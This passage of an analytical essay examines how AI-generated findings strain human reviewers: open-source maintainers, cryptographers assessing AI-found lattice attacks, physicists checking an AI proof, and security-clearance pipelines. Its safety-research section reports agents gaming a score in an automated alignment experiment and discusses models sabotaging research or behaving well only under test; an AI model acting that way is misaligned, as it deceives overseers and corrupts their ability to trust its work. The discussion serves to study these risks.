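Companies have patched their own software much faster. In the spring, Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. Customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 700 a week. That is about 30 times the average rate for Anthropic's open-source reports.

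Anthropic attributes most of the difference to who owns the code. Suppose an online shop finds a flaw in its own payment page. The engineer who reads the report already knows whether customers can reach the faulty part, and the same team is paid to fix the code, test it and deploy it. A flaw in an open-source library must first be triaged and reported privately. Then it has to wait until a volunteer has time to prepare a release that works for many users the volunteer doesn't know.

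The comparison is evidence that AI findings can lead to fixes quickly when the same organization receives the report and controls the code. However, the factor of 30 doesn't measure how much faster an individual engineer works, since many companies can fix flaws in parallel. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers contributed to the 2,100 fixes or how serious the flaws were.

Companies also have limited capacity to fix flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in the first month, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed. In July, Echo surveyed more than 80 senior security leaders in the US, and 37% said the biggest barrier to better software supply chain security was that they detect more vulnerabilities than they can fix. Only 11% planned to invest next in more detection. Echo sells products in this area, so its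 survey is weaker evidence than a count of patches would be.

### Maintainers who pause

The best record of how AI reports affect a small team comes from curl, a free tool and library that a huge number of programs use to transfer data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project received three or four security reports a week in September 2025. He described a security team of seven experienced maintainers. Each report took hours to several days to assess, and usually more than one maintainer worked on it. Only a small fraction of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

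Just over a year later, about ten reports arrived each day for several days in October 2026, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24. At that rate, 70 reports arrive in a week. If each takes one working day, the team needs 70 working days, but seven people working full-time on nothing else have only 35. A year earlier, four reports would have taken four days. The October rush may not have lasted, but even a short rush can take a long time to clear when a team has little spare time.

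By then, curl had already stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month of July 2026. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) justified the break by citing four months of heavy pressure. The project also postponed its next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up by August. Customers with paid support contracts still got full service, but Stenberg wrote that the project would read about anyone else's emergency in August.

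The pressure soon returned, and Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of September 5, 2026 that the team had stopped assessing reports for a few days to ship the delayed release properly. The same people review reports and prepare releases, so reviewing can delay the release that delivers the fixes. By late September the team had 22 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, and Stenberg doubted that they could manage many more in one cycle.

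On October 26, curl began handling reports of low and medium severity in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributes the change to an "avalanche" of reports that had overloaded all the key maintainers. More than 90% of reports in recent years were less than high severity, so the change opens most of the work to anyone who wants to help assess a report or write a fix. The drawback is that attackers can read about minor flaws before a patch exists. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a project that can't hire enough people to clear its backlog.

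The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports many widely used JavaScript projects, also paused its security team's work from September 17 to October 6 because a small group of volunteers could not keep up with reports that people had written with AI. The team stopped assigning official catalogue numbers to flaws in these projects and coordinating their publication. The foundation still promised to respond to critical emergencies and flaws under active attack.

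Gascón (2026), a member of the team, reports in *Newsletter #017* that none came. By October 25 the team had published 146 catalogue entries in 2026, compared with three in all of 2025. September was its busiest month so far, with 34 entries, even though the team stopped work on the 17th. The foundation has announced another pause from December 18 to January 4 and says that planned breaks are now a regular part of its work.

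The pauses show how little spare capacity these teams have, since a break for a few volunteers can stop the processing of security reports for a large group of projects. They are weaker evidence that pausing did no harm. Three weeks without an emergency is encouraging, but it is a short test, and a flaw that waited in the queue during the break may cause harm later.

### Sending reports without review

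Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers by launching OSS Scanner, a free service, on October 8, 2026. Anthropic's strongest models regularly scan the open-source projects that join. The reports go straight to the maintainers, and no person at Anthropic or an outside firm checks them first. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some include a proposed fix.

This removes the outside firms but leaves the checking to the maintainers. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) observes that Anthropic is solving a problem of its own, and that whether it also solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many can't. Unreviewed findings come without the usual 90-day disclosure deadline, and maintainers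 can pause the reports at any time.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic had penetration testers assess 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of the scans, covering 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

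Some maintainers are pleased with this kind of report. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on one of the most important encryption libraries, told Anthropic that early AI reports had been "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as human reports and sometimes better. Arapov particularly valued reports that included a working attack, because an engineer can verify those right away.

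Duplicates are a less visible consequence of skipping review. By VulnCheck's figures, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck interprets the rise as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while the reports were waiting. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding of the same bug as another of its own findings, which suggests a different cause.

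Anthropic found that many of the reports it had already sent were duplicates of this kind and removed them from its totals on November 2. KIberblick gives the number of unreviewed reports as nearly 5,000 in October, compared with 3,225 after the correction. If both figures count the same thing, about a third of the unreviewed reports that maintainers received were duplicates or findings that Anthropic later withdrew. A human reviewer might have caught many of them before they took up maintainers' time.

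### Two standards at curl

Curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. On November 5 it received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and another 23 findings that the scanner classed as ordinary bugs. The maintainers assessed the 45 over the following days. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

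The 11% success rate and the 85 out of 97 in Anthropic's test measure different things. The scanner's findings were real defects in 96 of 97 cases in the test (99%) and 41 of 45 at curl (91%). Most of the disagreement is over whether a defect counts as a vulnerability.

The samples also differed. Anthropic's test used only findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, while the scanner rated none of curl's findings above medium and 44 of them low. Distinguishing a minor vulnerability from an ordinary bug is largely a matter of judgment, and curl's maintainers had recently begun to dismiss more of the far-fetched cases that they would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities.

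The reviewers also differed, with penetration testers assessing the findings in Anthropic's test and curl's maintainers assessing the 45. The maintainers know how people use the software, and Stenberg remarks that AI tends to find theoretical problems that no user has ever run into. KIberblick reports a similar case in May, when curl spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings by Mythos and was left with a single low-severity flaw.

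The label determines how much work a finding creates. The team has to assess a claimed vulnerability promptly and, if it confirms the flaw, write an advisory and work out when the flaw entered the code, while ordinary bugs can wait. In September, a security company called Aisle sent curl 160 problems it had found while scanning for vulnerabilities, and said explicitly that they were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of September 25, 2026 describes the team choosing which ones to fix, in any order and with no deadline. The batch had more than twice as many findings as the later one from OSS Scanner but put much less pressure on the team.

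Anthropic could therefore save its reviewers and the maintainers considerable time by having the scanner label fewer findings as vulnerabilities. But the scanner would then sometimes mislabel a serious flaw as an ordinary bug, and the flaw might go unfixed for months. That risk looks small for curl, where five of 45 findings were vulnerabilities, all of them minor. It would be larger for a project whose code has had less scrutiny.

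The reports also took longer to use than necessary. Stenberg complains that they are far too long, even for simple issues. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems were still open. The maintainers had asked for the scan and value the fixes, but Stenberg says they may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

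### Checking before sending

Other programs send maintainers far fewer reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, at most one finding in 20 reached a maintainer.

In its own small program, KIberblick checks every finding and attaches proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% for Anthropic's program. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the gap, because both programs average about eight. But KIberblick chose its projects and published its own results, and maintainers may have had longer to fix the flaws it reported.

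Anthropic could provide a better test from data it already has. It has sent maintainers 1,862 findings that an outside firm had reviewed and 3,225 without such a review, but it reports only one patch total for both groups. Separate patch rates, matched by severity and date of report, would show how much work a reviewer's time saves the maintainer.

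## Domain experts who judge whether a result is right and what it means

Rerunning a program is enough to confirm a reported crash, but no routine test can show what a new attack on an encryption method means. That takes expert validation, in which someone works out whether the mathematics is right and whether the attack endangers anything people use. The maintainers of curl did a little of this work when they decided which of 45 claimed vulnerabilities were actually vulnerabilities.

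Few people are qualified to judge whether a result is right and what it means. Someone who can judge a new attack on encryption has usually spent years on a doctorate and further research in one branch of mathematics, and a specialist in a neighboring branch may be of little help.

The organizations that employ these people also need them for several jobs at once. NIST, the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards, had to assess a new AI-made attack in November 2026. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the agency is also reassessing its older standards and preparing to retire them earlier. It also has a queue of encryption products to validate, which an official told CyberScoop would be much shorter if the agency hadn't recently lost staff. Testing products and analyzing new mathematics take different skills, and an agency short of both kinds of staff can't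 easily move people between the two jobs.

### A new attack on lattices

The attack NIST had to assess came from Anthropic, which published it on November 30. Much of today's encryption relies on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography relies instead on problems that should be too hard for quantum computers as well. NIST's post-quantum standards include ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

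Both standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys short and computation fast, the standards use structured lattices, which follow an algebraic pattern. An attacker might be able to exploit that pattern, and an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a way for a quantum computer to do so. Martin (2026) explains in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three companion papers contain results supporting the security of lattice encryption.

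A structured lattice of this kind has a degree *n*, the size of each structured block, and a rank *k*, which is the number of blocks. Leaving out smaller factors, the attack takes about

n^(poly(k) × log n)

steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial growth, which is far slower than exponential growth. A simplified version without the rank shows the difference. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512. Cryptographers had expected the cost of breaking these lattices to grow much faster than the new attack allows.

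However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising *k* while keeping *n* at 256, and the computing resources the attack needs grow steeply with *k*.

### What the computer checked and what it left open

Anthropic released its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check settled whether each proof establishes a formal statement of the result, which might otherwise have taken human specialists months. It does not cover whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, and according to Martin, Anthropic says that only AI models had compared the two.

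Even a perfect match would not settle whether anyone's data is at risk. A theorem about what happens as *n* grows without limit doesn't directly show what happens at *n* = 256. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security implications people attribute to it. Cryptographers had to apply the attack to the standards' actual parameters and estimate the computing resources it would need.

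The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated how much computation the attack would need against the smallest versions of both standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, puts it at far more than 2^1000 (a 302-digit number) quantum operations, even under assumptions that favor the attacker. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. The panel used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the computation it needs, so AI was already doing part of the experts' work.

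However, CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using the highest security level each application can support, and standardizing more alternatives based on different mathematics. Standardizing those alternatives would create more work for the same specialists.

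Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reached a similar conclusion. He advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change is a bigger risk than the attack. He wrote that working out what the results mean for the standards would take "weeks or months".

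NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The statement gives no technical reasons, so it adds the agency's authority to the panel's conclusion but no analysis that outsiders can check. It also appears to cover only the published papers. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their models had found other weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice work, in encryption now in use. The companies reported these to the US government but did not publish them, so most experts cannot judge them.

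### Who sat on the panel

CIRG could publish its assessment so quickly because Anthropic had shared the results with several of its members on November 16, two weeks before publishing them. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government that day. NIST's statement therefore came 17 days after the government first had the work.

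The public learned of the panel when Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to its website during a weekend of rumors that AI had broken the internet's encryption. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) quotes a later post in which Weis called the panel independent and "not an Anthropic group". The site promised a statement but did not explain how the panel chooses what to review or whether it has any formal authority. Knodel observes that the announcement fed the rumors, although the group was meant to give calm advice.

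CIRG lists members from universities and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan. They serve in a personal capacity, and its site doesn't identify a founder or funder.

Judges with no stake in the answer are hard to find in such a small field. One panel member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That makes him unusually well qualified to assess an attack on them, but also gives him a reason to hope it fails. Anthropic also chose which experts saw its work early. The papers are now public, and any cryptographer who finds a cheaper attack can become famous by publishing it, so neither fact is a good reason to doubt the cost estimate. If the results were secret, outside cryptographers could not check a panel's judgment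 in this way.

An expert's judgment can depend heavily on seeing the work. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written when only the main paper's title was known, Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, concluded that some of the main forms of post-quantum encryption "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he saw no imminent danger. After the paper came out, he added that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. In that update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he says the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that scaling. He had the right general idea from the title, but he couldn't learn from it the detail that matters most for systems in use.

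### The Yang–Mills committee

A committee of five physicists and mathematicians faced the same division of labor in a field unrelated to defense. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. A theory of this type describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it successfully for decades without a proof that its equations are mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

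David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chairs the committee. The other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the prize problem, half of which the proof solves. The members are exceptionally well qualified and would be hard to replace.

On November 3, the committee was checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 25 that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had written stronger tests, and the proof had passed them.

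Lean could not have caught this problem, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid. Someone had to know what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory to see that the theorem fell short of it. A similar gap in defensive work could be dangerous. An AI system might prove that a program never leaks a password, but under a definition of "leak" that leaves out error messages. The proof would be correct, but the program could still reveal the password in an error message.

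The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier human work that the construction builds on. Judging this requires knowing the literature. Proper credit matters for the researchers' reputations, and it also shows other experts which ideas are new, which they need to know to understand what the AI contributed and where to look for further uses.

The committee withheld OpenAI's material while it checked the proof, and other scientists objected. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful because it allows a release to include an explanation of what the work does and doesn't establish. But they decided that the physics community should set such a policy, and they released everything they still held, marked as unassessed. An early release lets more experts look for errors, but everyone else has to guess what the result means in the meantime.

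The committee offered to look at other work on the theory and has since received several more submissions. It can't promise to review them all and plans to recruit more experts, so a shortage of people explains at least part of the delay.

Mathematics as a whole has a much larger backlog. OpenAI's October release of AI-made mathematics contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The release has already lost three papers, none of which came with Lean code, to a sign error. For many of the others, nobody has systematically tested whether the Lean code proves what the paper claims. If each paper took one expert only a week, the whole release would need almost 14 years of expert time. Mathematicians can share that work, and many of the papers may never matter enough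 to deserve a week, but someone has to decide which ones do.

### When the experts are wrong

So far the experts have served as the standard for judging the AI, but they are not always reliable. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Its first score was lower because errors in the human solutions had led graders to mark several correct answers wrong.

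Suppose there were three such answers. The model would at first have scored 46 out of 50, appearing to make four errors when it had made only one. As models improve, a growing share of the disagreements between a model and an answer key will come from mistakes in the key. Each disagreement also takes more expert time, since someone has to redo the calculation to find out whether the model or the key was right.

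These calculations at least had definite answers, so the experts could discover their own mistakes. It is harder for them to notice what they have missed. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration at NIST. HAWK had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, a newsletter from the company Qtonic Quantum.

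The reviewers hadn't necessarily done poor work. Confirming an attack is easier than confirming that none exists, because reviewers can check a working attack step by step, while a failure to find one may mean only that nobody has had the right idea. NIST's confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on the harder judgment. CIRG has asked AI companies to also report their failures, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies put in. Such reports would better inform these judgments, because if a strong model has used a great deal of computing power without breaking a scheme, that is useful evidence that the scheme is strong.

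HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, but they had already had weeks to validate the attack because Anthropic had shared it with them in June. The lattice panel also did much of its work before the public knew there was anything to assess. In both cases, early private access gave the experts time they would not have had if an attacker had found the weakness first.

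### A biological example

In biology, a laboratory experiment can often answer questions that experts can't, but it may be slow or dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues studied the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot orders for dangerous genes. They used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, into more than 70,000 variants with different sequences but, ideally, the same function. The existing software missed many of them. Its developers then updated it, and the new version caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

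The researchers estimated which variants were "most likely to work" from their predicted shapes and did not make the proteins. This is difficult to judge because a toxin can keep its overall shape but lose its effect after one change at the site that does the damage. A specialist in that toxin may be able to tell which changes matter, but few people know any one toxin that well. Making thousands of possible toxins to find out would be dangerous and could look like weapons development.

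Which variants work affects how strict the screening should be. If the software flags every remote resemblance, manufacturers need more experts to examine harmless orders. If it ignores variants that work, a buyer could obtain one. More AI-designed variants would help improve the software only if someone could tell which are dangerous.

### Safety research without an answer key

AI safety research is the hardest case because the most important test often can't be run in advance. A researcher who invents a way to keep models honest can try it on today's models, but it has to work on stronger ones that don't exist yet. A stronger model might also detect a test and behave well only during it.

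In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats evaluating the research as one of the central difficulties. He distinguishes between empirical alignment research, which consists of experiments on AI systems, and conceptual research, such as working out how a system might come to deceive its developers or whether a safety plan would work. People can evaluate much of the empirical work as they do in other sciences, by reading the code, repeating the experiment and testing its predictions. Conceptual work often cannot be settled by experiment or formal proof, and human experts disagree widely about existing conceptual work.

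Carlsmith describes two ways to gain confidence in research done by AI. People can examine the output, or they can examine the process that produced it, including whether they have reason to trust the AI system. If a system does excellent, honest work on problems whose answers people know, that is some reason to trust it on problems whose answers they don't. He therefore sees promise in automating empirical research first and using the results to make AI systems trustworthy enough for conceptual work.

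This plan depends on good behavior carrying over from work people can check to work they can't. A model that wanted to sabotage safety research would have good reason to do well on the checkable problems, and Carlsmith takes this danger seriously. The plan is still better than relying on human judgment of the output alone, because researchers can test for sabotage directly, for example by training a model to deceive and seeing whether the safeguards detect it.

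Anthropic tested automated safety research in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The problem was how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, which resembles the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used a small model as the supervisor and scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(trained model − weak supervisor) / (best possible result − weak supervisor)

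A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000.

The agents could make such quick progress because every idea received a score. Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers caught and excluded such tricks, which required understanding what the experiment was for.

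The best method scored 0.94 on new math problems but only 0.47 on coding, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic used it to train a full-scale Claude model. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the bottleneck in this kind of research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. They also warned that AI systems may eventually produce ideas that are much harder for people to verify. The experiment supports the first point fairly well, since a nearly perfect score was a poor guide to whether the method was useful in practice.

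Most safety research has no score, and neither did the test designs that METR's researchers rejected. An expert can reject ten bad designs in an afternoon, but if AI systems produce thousands of plausible ones, even a low rate of expert error becomes a serious problem.

Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 safety methods, of which 10 would work on stronger models. An expert accepts 90% of the good methods and only 5% of the bad ones, which would be an excellent record in a field with no known answers to check against. The expert then accepts 9 good methods and about 50 bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted methods work. A second, equally good expert whose mistakes are independent of the first's could review those 59 and raise the share that work to about three quarters. But experts who learned from the same papers and colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, so a second review by such an expert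 helps much less.

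## Security-cleared and otherwise trusted staff

Experts can judge a result only if they are allowed to see it. Most cryptographers, however skilled, lack permission to see the unpublished encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government.

Trusted staff are people permitted to see or use something sensitive, based on evidence about matters such as their honesty, debts and foreign ties. This evidence reveals little about ability, so a superb analyst with large hidden debts may fail a background check that a mediocre colleague passes. Work that needs both skill and trust needs them in the same person, which can drastically reduce the number of people able to do it. If a field has 200 specialists and one in ten holds a clearance, only 20 people can review a classified problem in that field.

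### Defensive work that requires permission

Governments classify much of what they know about attackers. If an intelligence agency discovers that a foreign military is exploiting a flaw in power-station software, a public warning could reveal how the agency found out. An AI system could help trace the intrusion, but only cleared staff can give it the data and read its answer.

Details of unpatched flaws are usually not classified, but a good description of one gives an attacker a long head start. Anyone who could read all of Anthropic's reports on unpatched flaws would learn of many possible attacks, so the company has to trust the staff of its outside triage firms as well as its own.

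A list of redesigned toxins that evade DNA screening, ranked by how likely they are to work, would help poisoners as much as the makers of screening software. Similarly, an AI model that can find and test security flaws for a defender can do the same for a criminal. Anthropic offers vetted users models with looser safeguards through separate programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to an applicant's account on bubbles.town.

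### How a US security clearance works

People can't apply for a security clearance on their own. US intelligence agencies start the process only after making a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. Contractors may request clearances only for the minimum number of staff they need. *DCSA Processing Times*, Ashley Jones's guide for employers on a job board for cleared workers, quotes a federal rule against building up "a cache of cleared employees". A company that expects a large volume of classified AI findings next year therefore can't clear 50 extra reviewers now in case it needs them.

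Once a person has a sponsor, they apply for clearance, a stage officials call initiation. The applicant fills in a long form about their life, and the sponsoring agency checks it and sends it to the investigators. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives 3 to 10 days as the usual time for completing the form. Investigators reject about 4% of applications for reasons such as missing fingerprints, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

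The next step is a background investigation, which includes checks of credit and government records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test and a psychological examination, and their whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average.

In adjudication, an official weighs the investigators' findings and decides whether the person is eligible. The head of the Pentagon's hearings office puts favorable decisions at 98% in the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss the handling of classified work. That office must give contractors' employees due process before the government denies or revokes a clearance. Over a year it reviewed 1,024 draft statements of reasons for denial or revocation and rejected 90 as factually or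 legally wrong.

People with clearances are under continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks and has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations. When a check turns up something such as an arrest, someone has to find out what happened. Each quarter, the system produces about 1.13 new alerts that need action for every hundred people enrolled. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency estimates that continuous vetting finds problems in high-risk positions three years earlier than periodic reinvestigations did.

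A cleared person who changes jobs may not have to repeat the clearance process, because one agency can accept another's decision. Within the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), acceptance takes about two days on average, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Moving to an intelligence agency can be much slower, and those agencies warn applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the process. An unresolved alert can also block a move. In *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, Jamison (2026) reports a complaint from the contractor MANTECH that such alerts had kept employees out of new positions, with no indication of how long the wait would last.

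Even a cleared reviewer needs an approved place to read classified material. An industry representative told NISPPAC that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months, longer than the average clearance takes. For a company with no such facility, accreditation may therefore delay work more than clearances do. A pilot program now lets small contractors and universities do classified work on a service provider's systems without building their own facilities.

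### What the 2026 figures measure

In September 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency told contractors that an initial Top Secret clearance was taking an average of 243 days. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, breaks this down into 20 days for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. That is about eight months, longer than Anthropic took to get from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. A Secret clearance, which covers less sensitive material, took 197 days.

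Other official figures look better, largely because they leave out the slowest cases or most of the process.

| Average | Part of the process | People covered | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 days | All stages | Industry, initial Top Secret, reported September 2026 | All |
| 227 days | All stages | Industry, initial Top Secret, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% |
| 205 days | All stages | Government-wide, initial Top Secret, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% |
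| 60 days | Investigation only | DCSA's high-risk cases, including Top Secret, first half of 2026 | Fastest 90% |

The 205-day figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*. The government recently lowered its target for the whole process from 114 days to 75.

The typical Top Secret case may not have slowed down at all, even though the average rose from 227 to 243 days, because only the later average includes the slowest tenth of cases. If the other nine tenths still took 227 days on average, the slowest tenth would have to average 387 days to bring the overall figure to 243, which is a believable length for difficult cases.

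By the same calculation, Secret clearances probably did get slower. Their average time rose from 156 days for the fastest 90% of cases to 197 days for all cases. The change in counting could explain the whole increase only if the slowest tenth averaged 566 days.

### Whether the delay has moved to adjudication

DCSA has sped up its investigations. The average time for high-risk cases, again counting only the fastest 90%, fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 60 in the first half of 2026. The agency's investigation backlog fell by 56% during 2025, to about 117,000 cases.

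Finished investigations then piled up awaiting adjudication. A DCSA official told NISPPAC in March that clearing the investigation backlog had sent a "massive influx" of cases to adjudication, where about 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases were waiting. The pipeline formula predicts this result when an organization speeds up one stage but not the next. Even if investigations took no time, the average contractor seeking a Top Secret clearance would still wait 146 days.

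It is harder to tell how much of the delay has moved. In the summer of 2025, high-risk cases across the government took 220 days on average, including 40 in adjudication. Contractors' cases averaged 126 days in adjudication in 2026, but comparing that with the 40 days would exaggerate the change, because the groups differ and the newer average includes the slowest cases. Disputed cases can spend months in adjudication, so including them probably raises the average considerably. ClearanceJobs' earlier report on contractors' cases offers better evidence. It found that adjudication was already slowing at the end of 2025, when DCSA still counted only the fastest 90% of cases.

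The investigators' backlog has also started to grow again. It fell to 98,000 cases in January 2026 but passed 152,000 in the spring. Part of the increase came from new applications and part from continuous vetting, where alerts awaiting a fuller investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Applicants therefore compete for investigators with people who already hold clearances, and every new clearance adds to the investigators' future work.

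### Poor data and late software

The government's figures deserve some caution. GAO checked 42 statistics on processing times from mid-2024 and found 86% of them inaccurate, a third by 20% or more. It looked at only seven agencies, but most of the errors came from a mistake by DCSA that affected 95% of clearances across the government.

DCSA was supposed to drop the slowest 10% of cases and average the rest. It did this for the total time, but for each stage it also dropped the cases that were slowest in that stage, so a case with a quick investigation and a very slow adjudication would be left out of the adjudication average. The published times for each stage were too short from 2020 to 2024, which may have hidden some of the delay in adjudication. DCSA has since corrected the method, so the 2026 figures don't contain this error. GAO's audit found that the Office of the Director of National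 Intelligence still had no proper process for checking the data it receives from agencies.

Software is another source of delay. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO testimony, reports that the government planned to finish its new vetting system in 2019 and now aims for the end of September 2027. The government spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors through 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO considers the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule.

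Officials want the system to approve simple cases automatically, which would leave adjudicators more time for difficult ones. An existing tool does some of this. In 2025 it produced over 102,000 favorable decisions at 34 agencies and saved an estimated 4.2 million days of waiting, or about 41 days per case. DCSA is also trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" in background checks and pass them up to a person, an official said in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). AI labor could help ease the clearance bottleneck in defensive work, although an official still makes the final decision.

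### Starting before the checks are complete

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Thirteen agencies reported more than 144,000 such approvals in 2025, which saved an average of 132 days.

Starting a job doesn't by itself give someone access to secrets, however, and many of these people work in positions that involve no classified material. Contractors can get temporary eligibility for classified work, but Ashley Jones lists several limits. The applicant must be a US citizen with no adverse information on file, and the eligibility normally lasts at most a year. It doesn't cover nuclear weapons data or the material that protects government communications unless the person already has a final Secret clearance. It might therefore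 not help a cryptographer who is needed for an urgent problem in military encryption.

Early access also depends on someone withdrawing it promptly when a check turns up a problem. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that auditors found such failures at about 20 US airports. Some workers received badges before their checks were complete, and some kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices. Early access to classified material is riskier than an early airport badge, even when the agency reacts quickly, because revoking access can't make someone forget what they have already learned.

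### Access to restricted AI models

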